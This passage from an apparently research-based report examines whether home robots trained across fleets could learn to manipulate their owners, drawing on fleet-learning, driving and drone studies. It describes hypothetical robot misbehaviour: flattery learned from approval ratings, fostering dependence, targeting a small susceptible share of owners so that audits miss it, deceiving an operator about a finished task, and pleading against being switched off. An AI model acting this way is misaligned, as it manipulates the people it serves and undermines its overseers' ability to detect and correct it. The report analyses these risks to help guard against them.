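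An owner who would miss her robot is attached to it, but she is dependent only if she could no longer manage without it, like the owner in the cooking example who never learned to cook. Andriella and colleagues treat the loss of autonomy as a central risk of personalized robots and ask when support turns into dependency. They draw on workshops and on debates among sixteen experts from fields including robotics, psychology and law. Those are good ways to identify a risk, but they can't show how often it occurs.

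The Qrobot trial by Meng and colleagues comes closer to testing dependence, because the researchers took the robot away from some of the autistic children who had been using it. Those children made greater social progress, which may mean that the robot had been displacing practice with people, and dependence can begin that way. However, the trial doesn't show that the children could not manage without the robot.

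A robot's owner also has few people to compare experiences with. The posts in a person's private feed are usually visible to others, and researchers can audit the feed, as Milli and colleagues did with Twitter. What a robot says to its owner at home leaves no public record. In Asch's experiments, as Vollmer's team recount, conformity fell drastically if even one member of the group disagreed with the rest. In a family, somebody is likely to object when the robot says something wrong. An owner who lives alone may have nobody to do that, and companion robots are aimed partly at people who live alone.

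Experiments with chatbots offer some indirect evidence about what companion robots might learn to say, since many of these robots talk through the same kind of language model. Han and colleagues studied people who typed messages to software and could close the window at any time, while Williams and colleagues used simulated users, so neither study can show whether a body would have strengthened the bond. A robot might even weaken it by misunderstanding people or getting stuck on the carpet.

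### How much of the day a robot is there

If physical presence is what makes robots persuasive, a robot has this advantage only while it is near someone. With the first version of its companionship feature, Astro spent much of its time alone because it was maximizing a simple measure of engagement. Every half hour, it went to the room where people had used it most at that time of day. Being there led to more use in that room, which made the robot more likely to choose it again, and it ended up in the same one or two places. Amazon employees who had it at home complained that it sat in empty rooms.

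Lee's team then tried a version that searched from room to room until it found somebody, but users considered this disruptive and excessive. The team settled on a version that tries at most three rooms, sometimes visits less-used ones, and stays if it detects a person. The researchers compared it with the original in their colleagues' homes, running each version for at least a week. The table shows the share of participants' time at home during which the robot detected anyone.

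| Home | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 6% | 7% |
| BB | 4% | 12% |
| CC | 19% | 25% |
| DD | 10% | 16% |
| EE | 4% | 12% |

On average, that is about five minutes in every hour for the original version and nearly nine for the revised one. The figures are rough, since the robot missed people behind it and, in one home, counted people who were only walking down the hallway. But they suggest that people spend far less time with even a mobile robot designed for company than with their phones. The reaction to the searching version also suggests a limit to how much of a robot's company people will accept, while a feed can fill any spare minute without getting in anyone's way.

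A robot's influence may also depend partly on its novelty. Deng and colleagues note that first impressions of a robot's body matter most in short encounters. Over longer use, people adjust their expectations to what the robot can do. The card game took about half an hour and Horstmann's experiment included ten minutes with the robot, so both measured reactions to a new machine. Interest can fall later, as it did among repeat users in *Signal or 'Noise'*. A robot has no daily influence on an owner who has stopped using it, although a maker that earns money from continued use has a reason to keep her using it.

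Robots may not lose their appeal any faster than other devices. Franklin and Ashton cite a 2008 home study by Kidd and Breazeal in which people preferred a robot to a computer and interacted with it for longer. Evidence either way is scarce because long studies are hard to run. Lee's team recruited twelve colleagues who worked on Astro, but technical problems and dropouts left usable behavioural data from five. The team quotes a 2013 survey by Leite, Martinho and Paiva, which found that long-term studies have few participants because they take so much time and recruitment is difficult.

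### From a changed action to a changed taste

Franklin and Ashton's conclusion holds only if people's preferences stay changed after the robot stops prompting them, and none of the studies described here measured that. The people who threw books into the trash presumably did not want to throw away more books afterward. The card players changed an answer, perhaps because they thought the robots knew better, so the change is weak evidence of what kind of drawing they liked.

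A simple model shows why this gap matters. Suppose that each day of use shifts a person's taste by an amount s, and that a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next day. After n days, the total shift is

s × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

The table compares three cases with invented numbers. A strong push (s = 3) stands for a persuasive robot and a weak one (s = 1) for a feed. A shift that fades quickly has r = 0.5, and one that fades slowly has r = 0.98.

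| Case | After 1 day | After 60 days | 30 days after use stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong push, fades quickly | 3 | 6 | Almost 0 |
| Weak push, fades slowly | 1 | 35 | 19 |
| Strong push, fades slowly | 3 | 105 | 57 |

A single laboratory session can at best measure influence on the first day. It can't distinguish a robot whose influence disappears overnight from one that leaves a large and lasting change, because both start at 3. If the robot's influence fades quickly and the feed's fades slowly, the feed's total effect overtakes the robot's on the seventh day, even though the feed adds only a third as much each day.

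People may also stop using the robot. Suppose both kinds of influence fade slowly, but the owner puts the robot away after 60 days and keeps scrolling through her feed. At the end of a year, the feed has shifted her taste by 50, and only about 0.2 of the robot's effect remains. The robot is the more serious case only if people keep using it or if it has a lasting effect, such as the loss of a skill.

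The value of r probably depends as much on what changes as on which machine caused the change, so a robot may have lasting effects in some areas and none in others. Someone who has made an evening walk part of the day could keep walking after the robot is gone, but probably would not keep agreeing to strange requests. The value of r is hardly better known for feeds, and the three-month experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on political animosity.

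To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign people either a robot or the same software on a screen, and leave both in place for months. They would then remove both and observe, some weeks later, what people chose to do when no machine was prompting them. Meng's team did take robots away from families, but their trial had no on-screen group, and it measured the children's anxiety and social skills, not how much they still wanted the robot.

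## Whether pooling experience across a fleet restores the scale of a recommender

The maker of a home robot can train one shared policy on the pooled experience of many deployed robots, a practice known as fleet learning. Pooling removes much of the data shortage that protects a household when its robot learns from that household alone. Whether it also recreates a recommender's incentives depends on what the maker rewards the policy for.

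### How a fleet learns to pack a phone

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained shared policies on up to 96 two-armed robots made by AgiBot, which took part in the research. They call the approach Collective Experience Learning. In one of their five tasks, a robot spends two to three minutes putting a phone, its case, a manual, a charger and a cable into a box and closing the lid.

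Every robot started with the same policy, which had learned from human demonstrations and corrections. After each attempt, a human operator marked it as a success or a failure and reset the table. Successful attempts went into a shared store. After a failure, the software took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the attempt ended and searched the store for similar moments, including those from other robots. The policy then learned to imitate the stored successes, with extra weight on the moments the search had found, and the robots used the updated policy in later attempts. So if a lid toppled off one robot's box, the shared policy got more training on how other robots had closed theirs.

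In one run of just under seven working hours, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, between 45 and 222 each. The researchers tested their policies in a total of 120 attempts on two robots that had contributed none of the training data. Training with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. Six people who steered the robots by remote control averaged 75%.

| Robots that contributed experience | Success at packing the phone |
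|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

The smallest fleets made the policy worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that a few robots don't collect enough successes to cover all the ways an attempt can fail. Each robot worked for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data, and the comparison can't separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more attempts. But more data was not enough by itself. When 16 robots imitated their successes without the search for relevant moments, the success rate fell to 64.2%.

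### Sixteen robots and eight jobs

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy for eight jobs on 16 AgiBot robots. Four robots handled grocery tasks such as restocking a freezer. The other twelve, in groups of three, made tea, juice and cocktails and packed shoes. The average score was 0.76 for a policy that only imitated people, 0.88 after reinforcement learning on recorded data, and 0.95 after four hours of learning on the fleet.

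Those four hours produced about 60 hours of robot experience, a little under four hours per robot. This added to 652.5 hours of earlier recordings, about half of them human demonstrations, so the short training time depended on a large amount of earlier work. The 95% figure is a plain success rate on the grocery tasks, but on the longer jobs trained evaluators scored each step and gave half a point for one that needed a second try. During training, people could take over to correct a robot, and the policy learned from those interventions too. The paper does not specify who judged success during training.

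In a longer run, the median attempt took 41 seconds to reach the central learner, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot. Lessons can therefore spread through a fleet as quickly as a recommender picks up a trend, at least at a site with a good network.

Pooled experience benefits a household only if the lessons carry over to its own home. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, using simulated robots that picked up household objects. They trained policies on up to 144 combinations of object and room, starting from a success rate of about 30%. Some methods used a critic, a network that predicts how much reward an action will lead to. With enough variety in training, these methods raised success by up to 58 percentage points in unfamiliar rooms and 39 points with unfamiliar objects. The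 gains from imitating successful attempts transferred much less.

Training on one object in 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects, while training on more objects helped with both new objects and new rooms. Performance on some objects got worse. After training on all 144 combinations, the strongest method overall picked up an unfamiliar wine bottle only 12% of the time, much less often than the policy it had started from. The results support the idea that robots can use skills learned elsewhere in homes that never contributed data, but the experiments were done in simulation and tested only lifting objects.

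### The trial count with 10,000 homes

A robot that gets 20 reactions a day in one home needs 1,000 days to collect the 20,000 needed to detect a two-point difference in approval. Ten thousand robots, one per home, would collect 200,000 reactions a day and reach 20,000 in about two and a half hours if the reactions arrived evenly around the clock. 1X planned to make that many robots in its first year of production.

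| Difference in approval | Trials in all | One home | 10,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 800 | 40 days | 6 minutes |
| 2 points | 20,000 | 1,000 days | 2.4 hours |
| 1 point | 80,000 | 11 years | 10 hours |
| 0.5 points | 320,000 | 44 years | 1.6 days |

This fleet would need a little over two days to detect the 28% rise in heart emojis that Meta's chatbot achieved, while one household would need more than 60 years.

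Much smaller fleets also gain a lot. If an engineer had split the 9,834 phone-packing attempts evenly between two ways of working, each of which succeeded about half the time, one day would have been enough to detect a difference of about three points, by the same formula. With 100 attempts from a single robot, the engineer could reliably detect only a difference of about 28 points or more.

200,000 reactions a day is still very little data by a recommender's standards. Twitter would show people as many items in fewer than 7,000 sessions, at thirty tweets a session. A fleet of this size collects as much data as a small app, which is enough to find subtle tactics but not to test millions of them.

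The calculation also treats 10,000 homes as one large home. If each robot alternates between two ways of speaking, this does little harm, because a cheerful family is cheerful toward both. But if each home keeps one version throughout, reactions from the same family partly repeat one another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of reactions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of reactions per home and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In the first two and a half hours, each home supplies only two reactions, so a ρ of 0.1 costs less than a tenth of the information. Over a long comparison it sets a limit. However long it lasts, 10,000 homes are then worth at most 100,000 independent reactions, and the smallest difference the maker can reliably detect is about 0.9 points.

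An average can also hide differences between homes. Suppose a chattier manner raises approval by ten points in 6,000 homes and lowers it by ten in the other 4,000. The fleet's average rises by two points, so a maker that looked only at the average would install the chatty version everywhere. Yu and colleagues found that even among robots of the same model doing the same job at the same site, two succeeded in most of their attempts and another two failed in most of theirs. Families are likely to differ more than these robots did.

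Pooling helps most with tactics whose effects are slow or permanent. A maker can try a permanent change only once in a single home, but across 10,000 homes it can try each of two versions 5,000 times. In the cooking example, the average ratings of the two versions differed by 0.11 after eight weeks. If household averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the maker needs only about 53 homes per version to detect that gap. It still has to wait eight weeks, because adding homes doesn't speed up the loss of interest in cooking.

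### A reward for the finished job

Both fleet systems reward success at a task. Wang and colleagues give a successful attempt a reward of 1 and any other attempt 0. For phone packing, the rules of the final test required every item to be in its place and the lid to be fully closed, and counted more than eight seconds without progress as a failure. An operator who applies a standard like this judges the state of the box, so whether she enjoys the robot's company doesn't affect the result.

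The argument that robots have an incentive to change people requires a reward that depends on a person's tastes, moods or beliefs, and these rewards hardly depend on them. A policy could still earn more reward by deceiving the operator, for instance by closing the lid over an empty cable compartment. That would be a serious fault, but the robot would be exploiting her limited view without changing what she wants.

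Both systems also count reward only within a single attempt. The discount factor in *Learning while Deploying* is 0.9999 per control step, with 30 steps a second, so a success five minutes away keeps about 41% of its weight. A success the next day would have effectively no weight, even if the attempt lasted that long. The policies receive only camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "Pack the phone," with no record of earlier users.

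These fleets have therefore gained some of a recommender's scale without optimizing for engagement. With more data, their policies got better at closing boxes and making tea. This is good evidence that learning from thousands of attempts does not by itself push robots toward manipulating people. We can infer little from it about a fleet that learns from how people feel, because neither experiment included a user whose feelings could affect the reward.

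### How approval could replace success

The learning method could serve a different goal with little modification. Yu and colleagues train on a single yes-or-no label per attempt, and their algorithm doesn't depend on what the label means. If the label recorded the owner's approval, the software would take the moments before she disapproved, find similar moments in other homes that had ended in approval, and imitate what those robots did. The fleet would learn whatever behavior had earned approval, which could be a better fold or, if the policy also controlled speech, a compliment given while handing over the towels.

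A maker might ask owners for ratings simply because it can't employ enough operators. The 96 robots finished about 24 attempts a minute, and a person had to label each one. At the same pace, 10,000 robots would produce about 2,500 a minute. Home robots will do chores less often than that, but the labelling would still be expensive. Software could judge success instead, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* cites a system by Ghasemipour and colleagues that lets robots practise this way with limited supervision. Such software can detect whether a shirt is folded, but not whether the family wanted it on a hanger. Wang and colleagues list users' preferences among the things that deployed robots encounter but fixed training data don't cover.

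If the owner rated the robot at the end of each chore, the reward would depend on her, but the planning horizon would stay short. The ratings would most directly encourage the robot to please her in the moment, which could include flattery. Fostering dependence would be harder to learn, because its benefits appear in later chores, which the robot treats as separate attempts.

Retention, or whether a household keeps using its robot, would extend that horizon. A maker with a commercial reason to reward retention would get only one label per home per month, which is very little for training a large network directly but enough for choosing between finished versions. If 90% of households normally keep using the robot for another month, the maker could detect a difference of about 1.7 percentage points with 5,000 homes per version.

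Automatically comparing policy versions across homes would close the gap with recommenders even if each version optimized only for today's rating, because the comparison would act as an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues tested. Thousands of connected robots would provide the large population that strengthened the effect in that test, and comparisons could be frequent because new policies reach the robots within a minute. Slow influence would again be the limit, since weekly comparisons would miss an effect that takes two months to appear.

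### One policy, different treatment

A shared policy with no information about its owner can learn only tactics that work on most people. If encouraging a bad habit raises reward with only 2% of owners, doing so in every home would usually lower total reward, so training would discourage it. Flattery might survive training because many people like it at least a little.

To target individuals, the policy needs information that distinguishes them, but it doesn't need a separate network for each home. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained used the same weights for every user, and it could single out the gameable 2% from a description in its prompt. Many talking robots already have the same kind of input in a user profile or memory. The model could learn from pooled experience which tactics work on which sort of person, and would use the profile or memory to identify which sort of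 person it is dealing with.

A camera could serve the same purpose without a stored profile. In most of their tasks, Yu's team cropped the images to the part of the scene the robot was working on. But a home robot that navigates around people needs to see them, and it may be able to tell that an owner is elderly or looks tired.

In one method that Korniak and colleagues tested, a robot selects movements much as a feed ranks posts. The policy generates 32 candidate movements, the critic scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The critic predicts success at picking up an object and receives no information about a user. If a maker trained it on owners' ratings and added a user profile to its input, it would score each action for each user, as in the framework that Huang and colleagues propose.

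A critic trained on thousands of owners might be useful from the first day in a new home, because it could predict the reactions of a new owner who resembles some of them. In Korniak's simulations, training on one object helped most with others of a similar shape; practice with spatulas, for example, carried over to knives. None of these fleet experiments tested whether experience transfers this way between people, and similarity between people is much harder to define than similarity between shapes.

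Williams and colleagues point out that targeting is also harder to detect than a tactic used on everyone, because the model behaves well with most users. If a fleet manipulated 2% of its owners, an auditor who examined 50 homes at random would have about a 36% chance of missing all of them, and would need to examine 149 homes to bring that chance below 5%. Complaints might not help either, since the targeted owners are the ones who approve of the robot's behavior.

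### What a fleet makes easier to find and correct

A maker that can use fleet statistics to discover a manipulative tactic can also use them to detect the harm it does. Suppose the maker keeps 5,000 homes on an unadapted policy as a holdout and gives another 5,000 the adaptive one. If half the owners would normally cook for themselves in a given week, the comparison could detect a fall of about three percentage points. A single home doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody can know how its owner would have changed with a different robot. But even across a fleet, comparing ratings alone would favour the robot that made people dependent, so the maker has to record something other than the reward, such as whether people still cook.

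Pooling also reduces some errors caused by too little data. After a few dozen trials, a lone robot may settle on flattery even if its owner prefers plain answers by ten points. If most people share her preference, a fleet of 10,000 homes could establish that in minutes, and every robot could start with plain answers. If an owner has unusual tastes, her robot would start with a policy that suits her less well and would have to learn her preferences from her.

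When something does go wrong, engineers can trace it and replace the policy on every robot. The system that Yu's team built attaches the policy version to each action it sends to a robot. In the network that Wang and colleagues measured, 99% of policy deliveries took 55 seconds or less, and the robots loaded the new policy between attempts. Delivery over ordinary home internet connections would take longer, but the extra time would probably be small compared with the weeks a habit takes to form.

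Pooling can also spread harmful updates. Without it, a flattering phrase that one robot happened on would stay in one home, but a shared policy could bring it to every home the same day. Makers can limit this by sending updates to a few hundred homes first, though they would have to wait long enough for the harm they are looking for to appear. A day is long enough to notice broken glasses, but eight weeks may be too short to notice that people have stopped cooking, and restoring the old policy would not get them cooking again.

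## Whether a robot's influence lasts once people learn its habits

A fleet of robots may need only hours to learn that a tactic works, but people learn too. If a robot pleads with its owner every night not to switch it off, she will soon find out that nothing happens when she ignores it. If people saw through most tactics this way, a robot's influence on them would wear off by itself, even where its reward gives it an incentive to change them.

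The most direct tests come from research on self-driving cars and drones, which often have to get people to give way.

### Influence as a gain for the robot

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) call a robot's new policy influential if it earns a higher expected total reward than the old policy and the person behaves differently alongside it.

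The definition requires a robot both to change its owner's behaviour and to gain something. Startling her doesn't count if the robot gains nothing, and neither does finding a quicker way round the sofa if she behaves as before. Read literally, the definition would also cover a robot whose improvement had nothing to do with the change in its owner, but the paper makes clear that the change has to help the robot. What the person wants doesn't have to change, just as a driver who brakes for a merging car still wants to get home.

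The standard way to produce influence is to have the robot plan against a model of the person. The robot looks for the sequence of actions a that maximizes

R(s, a, g(s, a)).

Here s is the starting situation, R is the robot's total reward, and g predicts how the person will respond to the robot's action a. One common version of g assumes that the person sees the robot's move and then does whatever is best for herself. This is a Stackelberg game, with the robot as leader and the person as follower. If g predicts that a driver will brake when a robot car pulls in front of her, and the car gains by slowing her down, it pulls in. Another version lets the person's strategy change between encounters, but only according to a fixed rule. Neither version allows for a person who changes her responses in some other way.

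### Drivers who stopped giving way

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested how long this kind of influence lasts, and the 2025 paper includes the same experiment. People shared a simulated road with a self-driving car on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, twelve times in each. The car's task was to slow them down, and its reward at each moment was

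−(speed of the person's car) − 10 if the cars collided.

The car modeled the person as maximizing her own score, which rose with her speed and fell by 100 for a collision. That penalty was ten times the car's own, which was a reason to expect that she would be the one to brake.

Forty-five people took part online. They watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Both groups could see their score throughout.

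At first, the car slowed people down. By the last encounter, online participants passed it significantly more often than in the first, and in-person drivers got significantly further along the road in all three settings. The online group had learned to ignore the car, while the in-person group anticipated it and drove around it. The exception was the online roundabout, where the car had little influence from the start and behaviour didn't change significantly. Participants rarely yielded there even in the first encounter, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

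The in-person drivers had practised until they reached expert-level scores, which makes it less likely that they simply became better drivers. But they practised without the self-driving car, so some of the later gain may come from getting better at driving near any other car. A comparison group that met a car not programmed to slow them down would have helped to show whether it did.

### Why people can call a careful robot's bluff

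Suppose a driver believes that the robot will give way with probability p. If she pushes ahead and it gives way, she gains G compared with waiting. If it doesn't, she loses L. Pushing ahead pays when

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L).

If L is three times G, she should push ahead only when p is above 0.75. If a robot always backs off to avoid a collision, she will soon learn that p is close to 1 and push ahead. She would give way more reliably as she got to know a robot that never backed off, because she would learn that p is close to 0, but such a car or drone would be too dangerous to use. A designer who wants people to keep giving way therefore has to make it hard to predict whether the robot will back off.

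In the 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues proposed three ways to do this. One adds small random errors to the robot's movements. Another rewards the robot for moving differently from one encounter to the next. The third rewards it for leaving the person unsure of its goals, such as whether it cares about avoiding a collision:

total reward = task reward + λH(b)

Here b is the robot's estimate of what the person believes about its goals, and λ sets how much her uncertainty counts. H is the Shannon entropy, which measures that uncertainty. It is zero if she is sure what the robot will do, and one bit if she thinks two possibilities are equally likely. In simulations with five types of driver, this third method slowed every type more than the standard method or random errors did.

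The researchers then tried it with a drone and eleven people, who walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while the drone crossed their path. With the standard method, the drone always backed off when a person came within a certain distance. With the new method, it switched at random between a shorter distance and a longer one. Each person met each version 25 times.

The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time in reverse (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001), so people gave way to it more. That test overstates the certainty of the result because it treated individual crossings as separate observations, though they came from only eleven people. The standard drone reversed more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .09). The experiment therefore shows that unpredictability increased the drone's influence,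 but it is weaker evidence that unpredictability kept that influence from fading. People may simply have been wary of an erratic drone from the start.

### Planning for a person who adapts

The 2025 paper puts the person's adaptation into the robot's model. It describes her with two hidden variables: z, her current strategy, such as driving defensively, and φ, the rules by which she changes strategy. Both can change as she gains experience:

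zₜ₊₁ = gₛ(sₜ, robot's action, person's action, zₜ, φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = gₗ(sₜ, robot's action, person's action, φₜ)

z plays much the same role as θ, the changeable cognitive state in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 formalism. Sagheb and colleagues argue that earlier models of this kind miss the changes in φ. A robot using their framework estimates z and φ from what the person does, then chooses the actions with the best expected total over all its encounters with that person. It may pass up a merge that would work today if the driver would learn from it to speed up next time. Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems, so designers have to use approximations for larger ones.

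Twenty people tested the framework in a driving simulator. They met three cars: one using the standard method, one using the standard method with random errors, and one using the new framework. They met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection.

In both settings, people made less progress with the new car than with either of the others (p < .001 for each comparison). The choice of car made a larger difference on the highway (F = 97.7) than at the intersection (F = 25.9). The new car also had fewer collisions than both others at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the car with random errors. After 30 encounters at the intersection, the new car was still crossing in front of people, though they had learned to get around the other two.

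Participants found the new car harder to predict than the others and said they had to change their own driving more. The car was rewarded only for slowing people down without a crash, not for being unpredictable, but planning for people who adapt was enough to make its behaviour hard for them to anticipate. Random errors didn't have this effect, probably because people can still easily tell that a wobbling car is merging.

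A home robot with a long planning horizon and a good model of its owner might likewise become hard to predict without anyone intending it. But the researchers' robots had a much easier modelling problem. In one simulation, the robot only had to work out whether the driver was acting as leader or follower, while an owner can change her response to a robot in far more ways.

### What unpredictability costs

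Unpredictable robots make people uneasy. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive in a simulator against three versions of a merging car, 20 times each. One version signalled clearly that it would give way, and another kept drivers uncertain. The third switched between these styles, becoming unpredictable when fewer than three of its last five merges had succeeded or when it estimated that the driver expected it to yield. Participants then rated each car from 1 to 7.

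| Version of the car | Median trust | Median comfort | Median tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Drivers took more and more advantage of the transparent car. The switching car discouraged this about as well as the unpredictable one and lost less of their trust, but drivers felt as tense with it as with the unpredictable car.

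The drivers had to put up with these cars throughout the experiment, but an owner can turn her robot off or return it. A robot rewarded for ratings or continued use would lose reward by being erratic, so unpredictability is probably less useful in a home than on a road. Switching might be a more workable compromise, because the robot would be easy to predict most of the time.

Mun's team also concluded from a simulation that whether people can predict a car's behavior matters more than what they predict. An openly assertive car held simulated drivers back no better than one that openly gave way. But this result largely follows from how the researchers programmed the drivers, who became aggressive whenever they had been fairly certain about the car for several steps and cautious when they were very uncertain.

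An experiment with real people suggests the opposite. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) designed an online game in which a person and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Each person earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

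For some participants, the self-driving car was always cautious and backed off if they pushed in. For others, it honked when they pushed in, then spent the next round honking and blocking the bridge until they could earn no more than two cents. If they respected the right of way in that round, it cooperated again in the next. The researchers calculated that going first earned only about two cents more than waiting, so pushing in against the second car cost far more than it gained.

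About 15% of participants never pushed in. Among the rest, 14 of the 31 who faced the punishing car pushed in only once, while all 16 who faced the cautious car did so again. Cooper's team found that people didn't understand the car's reactions when it didn't honk, so the punishment depended on their knowing its habits. Sagheb and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that robots quickly lose influence. That fits the cautious car, but the punishing car gained influence as people came to understand it. This was possible because it could penalize people without hurting anyone.

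### When learning a robot's habits increases its influence

People in a home often want what the robot is offering. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot for three weeks. They learned to interpret its movements, and some let it do more for them. In the first week, one woman didn't think of using the robot to ask people to move out of her way because she was so used to asking them herself. Later she had it ask for her in noisy places, because it was louder than she was. Another participant still preferred to use his own voice when only two or three people were around.

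These accounts come from a few people whose choices look sensible, but the accounts show how learning a robot's habits can lead someone to rely on it more. A driver can exploit a car that he knows will back off, but an owner who knows that dinner will be ready at seven can stop shopping for food. The owner in the cooking example adapts to her robot by losing interest in cooking, and that adaptation gives the robot its influence.

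Andriella and colleagues suggest that a companion robot's reminders and recommendations could gradually shape its owner's routines until delegating to it seems normal. They warn that the owner may not notice until she depends on the robot too much, and cite an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without the pet robot Paro. They expect the effects of short interactions to be easier to reverse. One case can't show how common such dependence is, but knowing Paro's habits better would probably not have reduced this person's dependence.

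### Influence that people don't notice

A person can't learn to resist a tactic if she thinks its effects are her own idea. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, calls such influence "hidden influence", a term from Tromp and colleagues. It argues that informing users about a robot doesn't make their consent meaningful if the robot has already steered the decision.

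Hidden influence is hard to demonstrate because asking people what they intend to choose may affect their choice. In *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, Newman, Biswas and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this by tracking people's eyes. Each of 99 participants chose one of three unfamiliar candies for a robot arm to hand over. Before the participant chose, the arm either stayed still, moved toward the candy they seemed to prefer, or moved toward the one they seemed to like least.

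The researchers' only evidence that the arm's movement changed choices was trends and participants' comments. Their guesses from eye movements were also weak, picking the right candy 44% of the time when chance would give 33%. Each person saw the arm move early only once, so the experiment couldn't show whether any effect would last. The paper cites an earlier study in which a robot's movements changed what 68% of 15 people had been about to do, but the effect weakened as they got used to it. Some unannounced influence may therefore fade too, though 15 people are too few to be sure.

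Small effects are hard for an owner to detect even if she is looking for them. Suppose her robot remarks on how tired she looks, and this raises the share of evenings when she lets it cook from 20% to 25%. By the sample-size formula, she would need about 1,100 evenings with the remarks and 1,100 without, or about six years in total, to detect the effect on herself. A fleet of 10,000 robots could collect enough data in a single evening. She may find the remarks irritating and tell the robot to stop long before the six years are up, but if she takes them as kindness, she has no reason to track their effect.

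### What recommender users can and can't adapt to

Recommender users adapt as well. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player and told them different things about how its algorithm learned. People who were told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who were told that it mainly used listening time. Participants also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they deliberately steer the algorithms on the platforms they use, and some said they ignore things they like to avoid getting too many similar recommendations.

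Recommender users are therefore less passive than many accounts of manipulation suggest. However, the people in this experiment were trying to get better recommendations, and they could respond only to the songs the player offered. Users of a feed seldom see which posts it leaves out, so someone whose feed never shows her local musicians can't skip or like them, and may not realize they are missing.

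A robot's owner can often see more of the alternatives than someone using a feed can. When her robot suggests chess for the ninth evening in a row, she can still see the piano in the room. She can also see the robot approaching, as the drivers saw the car. A companion robot's conversation is closer to a feed, because she never hears the answers it rejected.

### Which tactics should wear off

Few studies have followed the same people as they get used to a robot. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most research in public places examines isolated encounters or combines data from different users. The "long-term" influence in the 2025 driving study lasted for 30 back-to-back encounters, which is very different from months in a home. Any forecast for households therefore depends partly on extrapolating from driving.

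By that reasoning, learning a robot's habits should weaken tactics that an owner recognizes and can easily resist, such as pleading at bedtime, or blocking a doorway to make people wait if the robot always moves when someone walks toward it. It should do much less to weaken the influence of help that she welcomes and comes to rely on, or of remarks whose effect is too small to notice. It may even strengthen the robot's influence if the robot controls something she needs. If it did the dishes only after she had talked to it for ten minutes, she would learn the rule quickly, and knowing it would make her more likely to comply.

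The standard car in the driving experiments also kept using the same tactic after people had learned to beat it. An adaptive robot would drop a tactic that no longer earned reward and might find another. A robot rewarded for its owner's reactions could be left with tactics she doesn't notice or doesn't mind if she keeps defeating the ones she recognizes.

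## Whether richer feedback corrects the robot or gives it more to exploit

An owner who recognizes a robot's tactic can frown, push the robot's arm away, redo the chore herself or tell the robot to stop. If the robot can work out from these reactions what she wants, its designers have less need for crude measures such as time spent together. But the robot could also learn to produce or prevent any reaction that counts toward its reward.

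### How a robot learns from a push

Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. They give way like a spring and return to their planned path when the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed treating the push as evidence about the task. If a robot carries a mug too high and its owner presses the arm down, it should keep the mug low for the rest of the trip.

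The robot scores each path on a short list of features, such as how close the mug stays to the table and how upright it is. Write Φ for a path's feature scores and θ for the weight the owner gives to each feature. The robot knows the features but has to estimate the weights. When she pushes, the software bends the planned path smoothly around the point of contact and takes the result as the path she intended. It then updates its estimate:

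new θ = old θ + α × (Φ of the intended path − Φ of the planned path)

Here α sets how much a single push counts. The robot replans with the new weights before it finishes the movement. The rule follows from the assumption that people push toward paths they value more, but don't push harder than they need to.

Suppose the planned path scores 0.2 for closeness to the table and 0.9 for uprightness, while the bent path scores 0.6 and 0.8. With α at 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2 and the weight on uprightness falls by 0.05. The owner probably tilted the mug by accident, but the robot now gives slightly less weight to avoiding spills.

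In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a fuller account of this research, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tried updating only the feature that a push changed most. Twelve people taught an arm with each version of the rule. The one-feature version made fewer updates in the wrong direction and learned better when both the cup's height and angle were wrong. When only the height was wrong, it did better on the angle but worse on the height.

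In an earlier experiment, the team compared an arm that learned from pushes with one that sprang back. Ten participants used less force and spent less time correcting the one that learned. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other, though they found it no easier to predict. The method works under these conditions, but the researchers had chosen the features and shown participants the path to aim for. An owner at home may want something those features don't cover, such as less noise, and the robot would then attribute her push to the wrong feature.

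### When people step in and when they don't

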